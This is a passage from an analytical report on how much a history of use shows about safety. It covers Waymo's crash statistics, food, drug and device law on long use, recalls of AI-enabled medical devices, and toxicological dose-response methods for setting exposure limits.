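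The first two crashes happened within the 271.3 million miles. Two deaths in that distance is 0.74 per 100 million miles, lower than RAND's figure of 1.09 for human drivers. But a fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would have two deaths or fewer over the same distance about 43% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. To bring that bound down to 1.09, Waymo would need about 580 million miles with only two deaths, or about 710 million with three.

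Even that calculation uses a poor benchmark. RAND's figure includes freeways, lorries and motorcycles, and counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. The right benchmark for Waymo's streets could be higher or lower.

Waymo's evidence about deaths is indirect. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced a human driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the accuracy of the simulation. The large reduction in serious injuries also makes a high death rate less likely, provided that Waymo's severe crashes turn fatal about as often as those of human drivers. Three severe crashes are too few to check that assumption.

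### Many versions in one total

Waymo combines miles driven by many versions of its software and hardware. The table of hours in IEC 61508 would not permit this, since it requires an identical version. Waymo replies that splitting the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking routinely pool systems from several manufacturers. Waymo tests each new release separately before deployment and uses the road data to check that this process works.

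The reply is reasonable if the question is whether Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far, but a passenger wants to know about the version on the road today. Comparing Waymo's data through March 2026 with its data through June gives a partial answer. In those three months, the cars drove another 50.7 million miles and had about 27 more injury crashes, a rate of 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 over all the earlier miles. The drop could be chance, but there is no sign that newer software is worse. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found Waymo's crash rate falling, even though crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

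A single quarter of driving shows almost nothing about the death rate. Fifty million miles without a death would only support an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate.

### Which human driver?

Waymo's benchmark is the average of everyone on the road, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. A car could therefore be safer than average and still less safe than a sober, attentive driver, which is the comparison suggested earlier for the stop-sign detector.

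Waymo defends comparing its cars with the average driver because this shows how they change the present situation. It also says that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In simulations, however, it compares its software with an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. The 82% reduction is large enough that Waymo could still do better than a somewhat stricter benchmark. If attentive drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes (an invented figure), Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

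Another objection is that older cars have fewer safety features, so Swiss Re also compared Waymo with recent models. It found 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, nearly the same as before. Professional drivers would be another useful comparator. Waymo says that suitable public data don't exist, but *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used reports to a Californian regulator to compare crash rates in San Francisco. Automated cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often as Uber drivers but less often than two research institutes had estimated for human drivers, so the result depended on the comparator.

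A Waymo also has no driver to injure, and it sometimes travels empty. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to everyone inside or outside its vehicle. It adds that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injuries.

### Who holds the data

Critics quoted by Quartz want more independent evaluation, because Waymo or its partners produced much of the evidence. They also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and that severe crashes are few. Waymo responds to the concern about independence by saying that anyone can download its mileage, its list of crashes and the federal report number for each crash, and repeat the calculation.

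That allows others to check the arithmetic, but the mileage still comes from Waymo. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other operator because only Waymo volunteers its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by comparing types of crash instead of rates. Its results agree with the pattern in Waymo's studies, but this comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

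China's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, so that total does not support a claim about safety.

### School buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because several had driven past school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). The recall was meant to fix the problem, but The Verge Today (2026) reports that further incidents came to light afterward.

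A fleet can illegally pass stopped school buses for a long time and still have a low crash rate. Suppose that a Waymo meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, illegally passes one in every 100, and hits a child in one of every 1,000 illegal passes (all three rates are invented). Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would illegally pass about 540 buses and would probably hit either one child or none. One more crash would not stand out among 183 injury crashes. Illegal passes without a collision don't appear in the crash data.

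To show that the recall worked, Waymo would need to count how many stopped buses its cars have met since the software change and how often the cars failed to stop. About 3,000 encounters without a violation would support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. The hundreds of millions of miles driven away from stopped buses are not evidence for that claim.

The pattern was the same for construction zones on freeways. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June 2026 after its software failed to recognise closed ramps and roadworks. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, California. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles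 from state freeways*, The Straits Times). Both statements can be true, because driving into a closed construction zone can be hazardous even when it causes no harm. The published comparison excludes freeways, so it can't show how safe the cars are there.

Crash data omit some harm. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal reports. If a patient died because of one, the crash rate would not change.

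### Supervised miles

Miles driven under human supervision are much weaker evidence about the software than driverless miles. Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving that steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. If the car completes a journey safely, either the software drove well or the driver corrected it, so the record measures the two together, just as the Therac-20's injury record measured its software and hardware interlocks together.

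If the driver catches 99 out of every 100 dangerous errors (again an invented figure), the software could make 100 times as many as the crash record suggests. Supervision can also make driving worse. IIHS warns that monitoring a partly automated car is monotonous and tiring, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A poor record might therefore reflect inattentive drivers more than bad software, and the crash rate alone can't separate the two.

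Even a well-recorded crash may not show whether the software or the driver was acting. On 22 October 2026, a Tesla travelling at about 70 miles per hour killed a 71-year-old man crossing a freeway in Vallejo, California. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on, according to *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Dashboard video shows the car braking and swerving, but the police account doesn't establish whether the software or the driver did this.

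Supervised miles are more useful when the developer records every time the driver took over and works out what the car would have done otherwise. Kalra and Paddock describe Google doing this with its test cars, which had trained operators. The results depend on how accurate the reconstruction is and how consistently the operators intervene. Tesla's customers have no such training. Outsiders also can't fully examine the crashes of Tesla's separate robotaxi service, because the company redacts the descriptions in its reports to NHTSA.

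## How food, drug and device law treats long use

Food and drug regulators judged products by their past use long before driverless cars existed. Several laws let a maker skip some or all testing if people have used the product for long enough, and US device law lets a maker rely on an older product's place on the market. The engineering standards require hours of operation and a record of failures, whereas these laws mostly require a number of years and a rough idea of how many people used the product. None of these laws specifies a rate of harm that the record has to rule out.

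### Foods that people ate before 1958

Since 1958, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to approve a new food additive before anyone sells it. Congress exempted substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), and FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* describes two ways to qualify. A company can rely on scientific studies as good as those FDA requires for an additive. If people used the substance in food before 1958, the company can instead rely on a substantial history of consumption by a significant number of consumers.

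The eCFR's *Part 170—Food Additives* doesn't give a number for "substantial" or "significant". It defines "safe" as a reasonable certainty among competent scientists that the substance is not harmful under the conditions of its intended use. The legal test is therefore whether qualified experts generally agree that the substance is safe, and the history of use is only their reason for agreeing. If they stop agreeing, the substance loses its status, however long people have eaten it.

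Use can support the status only if it occurred before 1 January 1958. Use in other countries before that date also qualifies if a second, independent source confirms it. An ingredient first sold in 1960 has had 66 years of use, but its maker still needs scientific studies. Later experience can count against an ingredient, because new information can reopen the question of its status at any time.

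A history of use is evidence only about the kind of use that produced it. A herb that cooks have sprinkled on food for centuries has no comparable record as a concentrated extract in a daily drink. Even when FDA has affirmed an ingredient as generally recognized as safe (GRAS) with no limit beyond good manufacturing practice, a manufacturer whose use differs significantly from the one FDA considered can't rely on the affirmation.

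FDA's early decisions were less careful than these rules suggest. According to the eCFR, the agency listed ingredients as GRAS between 1958 and 1962 without a detailed scientific review, and began a systematic review only in 1969. It also revoked its old informal opinion letters because it might no longer have copies of many of them, and so couldn't identify all the uses it would need to re-examine.

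### The 2026 proposal

A company can decide on its own that its ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS) and sell it without telling FDA. In August 2026, FDA proposed making notification mandatory. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that the proposal would not introduce premarket approval, which FDA accepts it has no authority to require. A company could still sell the ingredient before and during FDA's review. Failing to notify would not in itself make the food illegal, but FDA would consider it when choosing which substances to review. Comments close on 9 December 2026.

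The proposal would exempt natural foods that Americans widely ate for their nutrients before 1958, if producers process them only in conventional ways and they have no known hazard. It would also exempt substances that FDA's regulations already list or affirm as GRAS. For other ingredients whose GRAS claim relies on common use, companies would have to file a notice with evidence of that use. If the ingredient is already on sale, they could file a shorter form instead within a year of the rule taking effect. Covington notes that this form need not give the legal basis for the claim, so FDA might learn that an ingredient is in use without learning whether the claim rests on common use or on toxicology.

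Nobody knows how many ingredients are involved. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the economic analysis of the proposal, assumes that companies sell between 1,000 and 3,000 substances on their own judgement. The lower figure comes from a 2011 estimate that left out ingredients in common use before 1958. The voluntary notices give some idea of how FDA responds to such judgements when it reviews them. By March 2025, FDA had finished with 1,215 notices. It had no questions about 961 of them (79%) and found the evidence insufficient in 23 (2%). In the other 231 cases (19%), the company asked FDA to stop evaluating the notice. Companies that never notify FDA may have weaker evidence than those that do, so these shares may not apply to them.

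FDA cites tara flour, which comes from the seeds of a South American tree, as one reason for the proposal. Hundreds of Americans fell ill in 2022 after eating a frozen lentil product, and its maker identified tara flour as the cause. FDA had not reviewed the ingredient before it went on sale.

### The European rules

In the EU, a food is "novel" if Europeans did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997, and a seller needs authorisation for it. A traditional food from outside the EU can take a simpler route if it has at least 25 years of continued use in the customary diet of a significant number of people in at least one non-EU country (EUR-Lex, 2021). The seller must also provide data on the food's composition, which show what product has this history and let assessors look for known toxins. Keller and Heckman's *Regulating Traditional Foods from Third Countries Within EU has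 Produced Mixed Results* adds that the food must come from farming or another form of primary production, so a synthetic ingredient cannot qualify.

The seller notifies the European Commission. National authorities and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then have four months to raise reasoned safety objections. If none of them objects, the Commission authorises the food, as it did in 2018 for fonio, a West African cereal. If any of them does, the seller can submit a fuller application, which EFSA assesses.

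The European Union's *Directive 2004/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) requires a longer record for traditional herbal medicines. The product or a corresponding one must have been in medicinal use for at least 30 years, normally including 15 within the EU. The applicant doesn't have to run clinical trials, and the product's benefits need only be plausible. But the medicine must be suitable for use without a doctor's supervision, at a stated strength and dose, and its advertisements must state that its use is "exclusively based upon long-standing use".

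According to the directive's preamble, a long tradition doesn't rule out safety problems, so authorities can demand any data they need to assess safety. Applicants don't have to prove the history of use for herbal substances on an EU list. The committee that proposes entries for this list wants laboratory tests for damage to DNA, because centuries of use are poor evidence about cancer. If a substance comes off the list, existing registrations lapse unless the holder supplies the full documents within three months, according to LawPlayer's *Article 16f of Directive 2004/24/EC*.

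For other medicines, the period is shorter but the evidence has to be better. An applicant can replace its own animal tests and clinical trials with published literature if the active substance has been in well-established medicinal use in the EU for at least ten years and the literature shows that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. The ten years start with the first systematic and documented use. Assessors also consider how much of the substance patients have used, how much scientific interest it has attracted and whether published assessments agree. The applicant must include unfavourable studies.

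### Substantial equivalence

Under US law, a manufacturer can get many medical devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA can require clinical data for this, but often doesn't.

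The chain of predicates starts with devices that were on sale before 28 May 1976, when Congress brought medical devices under this system. Those devices could stay on sale without new evidence, and later devices could claim equivalence to them. A manufacturer can also choose a predicate that was itself cleared by equivalence. The law sets no minimum period of use, so a predicate may have been on sale for only a month. It doesn't need a good record either. The law excludes a predicate that FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded, but not one that its maker voluntarily stopped selling.

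For devices that need full approval, FDA's regulations are more explicit about what past use can prove. "Valid scientific evidence" includes controlled trials, studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. It excludes isolated case reports, random experience and reports too vague to evaluate scientifically. FDA can still use this weaker material to identify devices of questionable safety. For example, ten vague complaints about a health chatbot would be a reason to investigate it.

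| Rule | Years of use | Population | Conditions of use | Who decides | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US food: common use | No minimum, but all before 1958 | A significant number of consumers | The intended food use | The company, relying on expert consensus; FDA can disagree | New information or a significantly different use |
| EU: traditional food | 25 | A significant number of people in a non-EU country | Customary diet; sold for the authorised uses | European Commission | New safety information or a ban elsewhere, which sellers must report |
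| EU: traditional herbal medicine | 30, normally 15 in the EU | No number | Stated dose, without a doctor's supervision | National medicines authority | Evidence of harm or removal from the EU list |
| EU: well-established medicine | 10 in the EU | Extent of use considered, no number | The medical use that the literature covers | National authority or European Commission | Evidence that risks outweigh benefits |
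| US device: substantial equivalence | None | None | Same intended use as the predicate | FDA | A significant change to the device, or an FDA decision to require full approval |

The EU periods are far longer than the life of most AI models. ChatGPT Health launched in January 2026 and, unlike salt or fonio, can change through software updates. It would reach ten years of use in 2036 only if OpenAI kept the same model running. Substantial equivalence requires no history of use, so it is practical for AI components, but clearance provides little evidence about how they perform in use.

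### Aristolochic acid

Healers in Europe and Asia used *Aristolochia* plants for centuries to treat complaints from arthritis to snakebite, so the plants would have passed the 30-year test on length of use alone. But they contain aristolochic acid, which destroys kidney tissue and causes cancer of the urinary tract.

In the early 1990s, doctors in Brussels noticed kidney failure in women who had attended the same slimming clinic. The clinic's capsules contained *Aristolochia*, which a supplier had delivered in place of another Chinese herb with a similar name. More than 100 patients developed kidney disease. Surgeons later removed the kidneys and ureters of 39 of them as a precaution, and found cancer in 18.

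The patients at the Brussels clinic took the plant by mistake, for a purpose and a length of time that tradition didn't cover. Those departures from tradition don't explain what happened in Taiwan, where doctors prescribed *Aristolochia* in the ordinary way. Prescription records from 1997 to 2003 suggest that roughly a third of the population received some. Taiwan had the world's highest reported rate of cancer of the upper urinary tract, and researchers found the acid's characteristic mutations in many of the tumours.

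Traditional healers could hardly have linked the herb to kidney failure and cancer, because the kidneys fail slowly, the cancer can take years to appear, and both also occur in people who never took it. Scattered use had hidden the pattern for centuries, but it became visible in Brussels because many previously healthy women had taken the same capsules at about the same time and had records at one clinic.

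### Partially hydrogenated oils

Food manufacturers make partially hydrogenated oils by adding hydrogen to vegetable oil, which makes it firmer and slows spoilage. Americans had cooked with these oils since 1911, and companies treated them as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) because of that history. Partial hydrogenation also produces trans fat, which raises harmful cholesterol in the blood and lowers protective cholesterol.

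FDA decided in 2015 that experts no longer agreed partially hydrogenated oils were safe in food, and gave most manufacturers until 2018 to stop using them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had estimated that removing the remaining trans fat could prevent up to 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year. That was at most a little over 1% of the roughly 600,000 Americans heart disease was killing each year. Doctors could not have attributed a particular heart attack to the oils, and the effect was too small to notice in the national total.

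This history had everything the common-use rule requires, including decades of consumption by almost the whole population, but it lacked a comparison with people who ate less of the oils. In 1990, researchers made that comparison by feeding volunteers diets with different fats and measuring their cholesterol over a few weeks. Large studies that followed people for years then linked higher trans fat intake to more heart disease. FDA's decision came 25 years after that first feeding experiment, partly because the oils were already in thousands of foods.

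If a chatbot's advice made users with chest pain wait slightly longer before calling an ambulance, the extra deaths would be just as hard to tell from other heart attack deaths.

### Metal-on-metal hips

Most artificial hips have a ball that moves against a plastic or ceramic surface. In the ASR XL, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, a metal ball moved inside a shallow metal cup. The FDA cleared it in 2005 without a clinical trial because it judged the hip substantially equivalent to earlier ones. In some patients, the metal surfaces shed particles of cobalt and chromium that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. In British data, about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years, several times the rate for conventional hips.

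Researchers later traced the implant's chain of predicates and found 95 devices spanning more than five decades, including early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. The equivalence test didn't require anyone to look at the operating history of those hips.

A chain of devices that starts with a good one can still end with a bad one. If each of 20 successive devices had a failure rate 5% above its predecessor's (an invented figure), the 20th would fail about 2.7 times as often as the original. A trial would be unlikely to detect any one of these increases. If 3% of the older hip implants needed another operation within five years, a conventional trial would need about 200,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase in that rate.

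The operating history of the ASR hips themselves was good evidence. National registries in Australia and in England and Wales recorded each artificial hip, its model and any later operation. Because they had both the number of failures and the number of hips at risk, they could show that the ASR was failing more often than other models. In 2016, FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips to apply for full approval, which a manufacturer can't get by showing that its hip is equivalent to an older one.

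### The case for relying on history

Long use still has some value as evidence, and requiring trials in every case instead would be wasteful. Nutritional Outlook, a trade magazine, calls Congress's 1958 decision pragmatic because people had already used ingredients such as spices for hundreds or thousands of years. The National Consumers League's *New Food Policy Reforms Are a Step Forward for Consumers* supports stricter oversight but still calls the exemption necessary for ingredients such as salt, vinegar and flour. FDA's regulations also state that listing every GRAS substance would be impracticable.

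A history of use also covers far more people than a trial can. If a food causes a severe reaction in one person in 100,000, a trial needs about 300,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Among a million people who eat the food, about ten will react. The people who eat it also include children, pregnant women and the very old, whom trials often leave out. Where earlier studies have answered a question, repeating them exposes patients or animals to risk for no benefit. EU medicines law gives this reason for avoiding repeated tests and applies it through the ten-year rule.

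These advantages apply mainly to harm that appears soon after use and is unusual enough to prompt questions. Tara flour had no comparable history of use, but people fell ill soon after eating it, and the company withdrew the lentil product within weeks. A food that quickly made many people ill would never acquire a good reputation. Salt is the standard example of a time-tested ingredient, and nobody doubts that a pinch is harmless, but it took decades of studies to establish how much heart disease and stroke people suffer from eating too much of it.

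For AI components, this kind of evidence is best suited to failures that users can see and trace immediately. If an online shop's chatbot quotes the wrong price, the customer or the shop will usually find out at checkout. A million orders with a complete record of disputed prices would therefore be useful evidence about pricing errors, but almost no evidence about whether the chatbot gave bad advice on taking a medicine.

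### AI-enabled medical devices

Nearly all the AI-enabled medical devices on the US market were cleared as substantially equivalent to a legally marketed device, called the predicate. The predicate doesn't have to use AI if the new technology raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024, and used FDA's summaries to check whether each had clinical validation, meaning a test on data from patients.

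Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, in 182 recall events. The manufacturers attributed most of these events to diagnostic or measurement errors (109) or to delayed or lost function (44). Only 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards.

In 79 of the 182 events (43%), the recall came within a year of clearance, about double the share reported for all devices cleared by equivalence. Part of this difference could arise because many AI devices are new and have had little time for a late recall. To allow for different lengths of follow-up, Lee and colleagues also calculated the proportion of devices still free of recalls after each year. It was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. These figures imply that about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over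 the two after that. Recalls were therefore concentrated early even after allowing for follow-up, which suggests that clearance missed some problems that emerged in early use.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty. If a device with reported validation had a 4% chance of being recalled, a similar device without it would have about a 10% chance. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials.

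The link may not be causal. The calculation didn't adjust for how many units were in use, and people have more chances to find a fault in a device used in a thousand hospitals than in one used in ten. Wider use might also help explain why devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, although Lee and colleagues suggest the reason is pressure from investors to launch quickly. FDA's summary may also omit testing that a company did. Because nearly all the devices came through the same route, the study can't show whether full approval would have prevented the recalls.

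In a second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren and Caiani (2026) analysed 903 devices and also found more recalls where information about clinical studies was missing. Both studies use FDA's public records and probably cover many of the same devices, so the second is only partly independent. Ren and Caiani also estimated that devices with reports of incorrect use had about three times the hazard of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, which is compatible with no increase. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers in the earlier study.

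A low recall rate is weak evidence of safety, because cases that a device misses, as Epic's sepsis model did, may never prompt a recall. Lee and colleagues also counted a software update only if its maker had labelled it a recall, so a company could correct a dangerous error without its device being counted among the 60 recalled.

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective testing, in which researchers plan the study before collecting patients' results, or issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Under the second option, the manufacturer would have to collect evidence during the early period, when recalls are most common, and the device could not stay on sale merely because nobody had reported a problem.

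## How dose-response data set a permitted exposure

People ate trans fat for decades without noticing the harm, but researchers found evidence of it within weeks by feeding volunteers different fats. Toxicologists run similar experiments, usually by giving groups of animals different doses of a substance. They count how many animals each dose harms and use the results to work out how much of the substance a person may take in every day.

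### From dose groups to a daily limit

Suppose a laboratory adds a substance to the feed of three groups of 50 rats for most of their lives, and gives a fourth group ordinary feed. At the end it checks every rat for liver damage (all the figures are invented):

| Daily dose, mg per kg of body weight | Rats with liver damage, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 30 | 9 |
| 100 | 24 |

The traditional method compares each dosed group with the undosed one. Three cases at 10 mg against none in the undosed group could easily be chance. If 10 mg had no effect, three cases among the 100 rats in the two groups would all fall in the dosed group about one time in eight. At 30 mg, nine cases against none would happen by chance only about one time in 760, so that dose almost certainly did harm.

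Toxicologists would call 10 mg the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose at which the study detected no harmful effect, and 30 mg the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL). They use the NOAEL as the point of departure, the dose from which they calculate the limit.

Regulators then divide the point of departure by uncertainty factors. For an animal study, they usually divide by 100, which is a factor of 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, multiplied by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. A point of departure of 10 mg per kg of body weight a day therefore gives a limit of 0.1 mg per kg a day, or 7 mg a day for an adult who weighs 70 kg. EPA calls this limit a reference dose. EFSA, the European food regulator, calls it an acceptable daily intake when the substance is a food additive or a pesticide residue.

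Davis and Gift's *Benchmark Dose Modeling Introduction* lists three more factors that EPA's chemical assessment programme can apply: one for a study that was too short, one for a study that found harm at every dose, and one for missing types of data. Each factor is 10, 3 (the square root of 10, rounded) or 1. If the rats had eaten the substance for only three months, and nobody had tested its effect on pregnancy, assessors might divide by a further 10 and a further 3, which would lower the adult's limit from 7 mg to about 0.23 mg.

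The factors are mostly conventions used in place of missing measurements. Nobody in this example knows how much more sensitive people are than rats. A person who takes in 8 mg a day has lost a little of the safety margin, but the study doesn't show that this person is in danger.

### What a "no effect" dose can hide

Three rats had liver damage at the dose labelled "no observed adverse effect". Even if none had, the true rate could have been substantial. By the zero-failure calculation described earlier, if none of 50 animals is affected, the true rate could be up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. The upper bound is 14% for 20 animals and 26% for ten. EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) gives slightly higher figures, such as 7% for 50 animals, which match the upper end of a two-sided interval.

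Effects of this size are common at real NOAELs. EPA estimates from simulations and reanalyses of animal experiments that the average rate of harm at these doses is 5% to 20% above the rate in undosed animals. The UK's Committee on Toxicity, in *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework*, quotes the toxicologist Wout Slob, who calls it "a prominent misconception" that a NOAEL is a dose without effects.

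A smaller study also tends to produce a higher NOAEL. Suppose the laboratory had used only ten rats per group and found damage in none, one, two and five of them, which is roughly the same pattern. Two cases against none would happen by chance about one time in four, so 30 mg would become the NOAEL. The adult's limit would triple to 21 mg a day because the smaller study was less able to detect the damage.

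The result also depends on the choice of doses, since the NOAEL has to be one of them. If the laboratory had left the 10 mg group out of the larger study, it would have found no NOAEL. Assessors would then usually start from the 30 mg dose and apply an additional factor of up to 10. In his slides on probabilistic risk assessment, Chiu (2020) calls a NOAEL that rests on statistical significance "fundamentally flawed".

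### The benchmark dose

The alternative is to choose the size of the effect first and then estimate the dose that causes it. Assessors call the chosen effect the benchmark response. When a study counts harmed animals, it is often an extra risk of 10%, where

extra risk = (rate at the dose − rate without the substance) / (1 − rate without the substance)

The estimated dose is the benchmark dose. To find it, assessors fit a curve to all the groups together. A simple one that fits the rat study is

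chance of liver damage = 1 − e^(−0.0065 × dose)

This curve predicts damage in about 6%, 18% and 48% of rats at the three doses, and in 10% at the benchmark dose of 16 mg per kg. Because the data are limited, assessors use the lower 95% confidence bound on the benchmark dose (BMDL) as the point of departure. For this curve, the BMDL is 12.4 mg per kg.

| Rats per group | NOAEL, mg/kg | Adult's limit from the NOAEL | BMDL, mg/kg | Adult's limit from the BMDL |
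|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 7 mg a day | 12.4 | 8.7 mg a day |
| 10 | 30 | 21 mg a day | 8.3 | 5.8 mg a day |

The smaller study gives a higher limit if the limit is based on the NOAEL, but a lower one if it is based on the BMDL. This is a major reason EPA and EFSA prefer the benchmark dose, which gives a company that wants a high limit a reason to run a large study. The benchmark dose can also lie between the tested doses, and assessors can often calculate it even when every tested dose did harm.

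The calculation still requires judgement, because several curves may fit the same data but give different estimates at low doses. EPA's guidance recommends comparing them using a statistical score that improves with closer fit and worsens with added complexity. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for EFSA, instead recommends averaging the curves, with more weight on those that the data support better. For measurements such as organ weight, it uses eight curve shapes, each with two assumptions about how individual animals vary, which makes 16 models.

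Someone also has to decide how large an effect must be to matter. For example, losing 1% of body weight may be trivial and losing 20% serious. When there is no better basis for choosing, EPA allows assessors to use a change equal to one standard deviation among the undosed animals. More and colleagues are stricter and say assessors shouldn't use an effect to set a limit unless experts can justify a particular change as biologically relevant.

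The Committee on Toxicity records a suggestion that a BMDL might need additional uncertainty factors because that dose may harm up to 10% of animals. More and colleagues apply the same factors whether the starting point is a BMDL or a NOAEL. They report that the effect at a NOAEL averages close to 10% in studies that count affected animals, so the older NOAEL method started from a similar, though unstated, effect. This is a good reason to treat the two methods alike, but it doesn't show that a factor of 100 is enough for either.

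Some data are too poor to yield a benchmark dose. If all the dosed groups show the same high rate of damage, the curve must rise somewhere below the lowest dose, and the benchmark dose could be just under that dose or thousands of times smaller. EPA's preferred remedy is to test lower doses.

### Margin of exposure

Assessors can also compare the point of departure directly with what people take in. The margin of exposure is

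margin of exposure = point of departure / estimated exposure

If people take in 0.02 mg per kg a day and the point of departure is 10 mg, the margin is 500. EFSA uses this ratio when it lacks the data to set a daily limit. It also uses it for substances that both damage DNA and cause cancer, because toxicologists widely assume that any exposure to these is undesirable. The ratio helps show which substances need attention first, but someone still has to decide how large a margin is enough.

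### When low exposure replaces testing

Many substances found in food in tiny amounts have never been tested in a long animal study. For some of them, assessors use the threshold of toxicological concern, an exposure so low that harm is unlikely even if the substance is among the more toxic of its kind. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) explains how EFSA applies it.

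The main thresholds come from a database of 613 chemicals with 2,941 NOAELs. A set of 33 questions, mostly about chemical structure, sorts the chemicals into three classes. Class I chemicals have simple structures that the body easily breaks down, and Class III chemicals have structures that give no strong reason to presume safety. Researchers took the most conservative NOAEL for each chemical, found the level that 95% of these NOAELs exceed in each class, and divided it by 100 to get the threshold. Separate analyses produced lower thresholds for two groups of special concern.

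| Type of substance | Threshold, micrograms per kg of body weight a day |
|---|---|
| May damage DNA or cause cancer | 0.0025 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates (chemical families that include many insecticides) | 0.3 |
| Class III | 1.5 |
| Class II | 9 |
| Class I | 30 |

An assessor uses a substance's structure to find its class, then compares people's estimated exposure with the threshold for that class. If exposure is below the threshold, the probability of harm is low and the substance isn't a priority for testing. If exposure is above it, the substance isn't necessarily harmful, but the assessor needs evidence about the substance itself.

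The invented rat study gave a limit of 0.1 mg per kg, which is 67 times the Class III threshold. A company without such a study for a Class III substance can therefore rely on the threshold only if people take in very little of it.

The level used for each class is chosen so that about 5% of its chemicals have a NOAEL below it. In Class III that is about 22 of 448 chemicals. For these, the NOAEL is less than 100 times the threshold, although exposure at the threshold wouldn't necessarily cause harm. Class II contains only 28 chemicals, so its threshold depends on the one or two most toxic of them. For this reason, EFSA's scientific committee recommended in 2012 that Class II substances be treated as Class III, but a later workshop with the World Health Organization kept Class II.

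The approach works only if the new substance resembles those in the database. More and colleagues exclude metals, proteins and nanomaterials, which the database doesn't represent. They also exclude some exceptionally potent carcinogens and substances that build up in the body. Assessors cannot use a threshold where EU law requires toxicity data, or where enough data about the substance already exist. The exposure estimate must cover people who eat unusually large amounts of the food, as well as children, who eat more relative to their weight than adults.

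### Thresholds and straight lines

A permitted exposure is usually far below any dose tested in the laboratory, so it depends on the shape of the dose-response curve where there are no data. For most kinds of harm other than cancer, toxicologists have traditionally assumed a threshold, a dose below which there is no effect, because the body can often clear small amounts of a substance or repair the damage they do. Paracetamol, for example, produces a toxic by-product that the liver neutralises at ordinary doses. Serious damage begins when an overdose uses up the substance the liver needs to do this.

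For cancer, the traditional assumption is that risk falls in a straight line to zero as the dose falls to zero, so every dose carries some risk. One reason EPA gives is that a single mutation could in theory start a tumour. Another is that a substance may add to processes that already cause cancer in the population. Some people would then be past any threshold before exposure, so even a small dose would cause a few more cases.

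The choice can change the limit by a factor of 1,000. If the liver damage in the rat study has a threshold, the BMDL supports a limit of 8.7 mg a day for an adult. Suppose instead that the same numbers referred to tumours and the assessor drew a straight line from 10% extra risk at the BMDL down to zero risk at zero dose. The risk at 8.7 mg a day could then be as high as one in 1,000, and keeping it below one in a million would require a limit of 8.7 micrograms a day.

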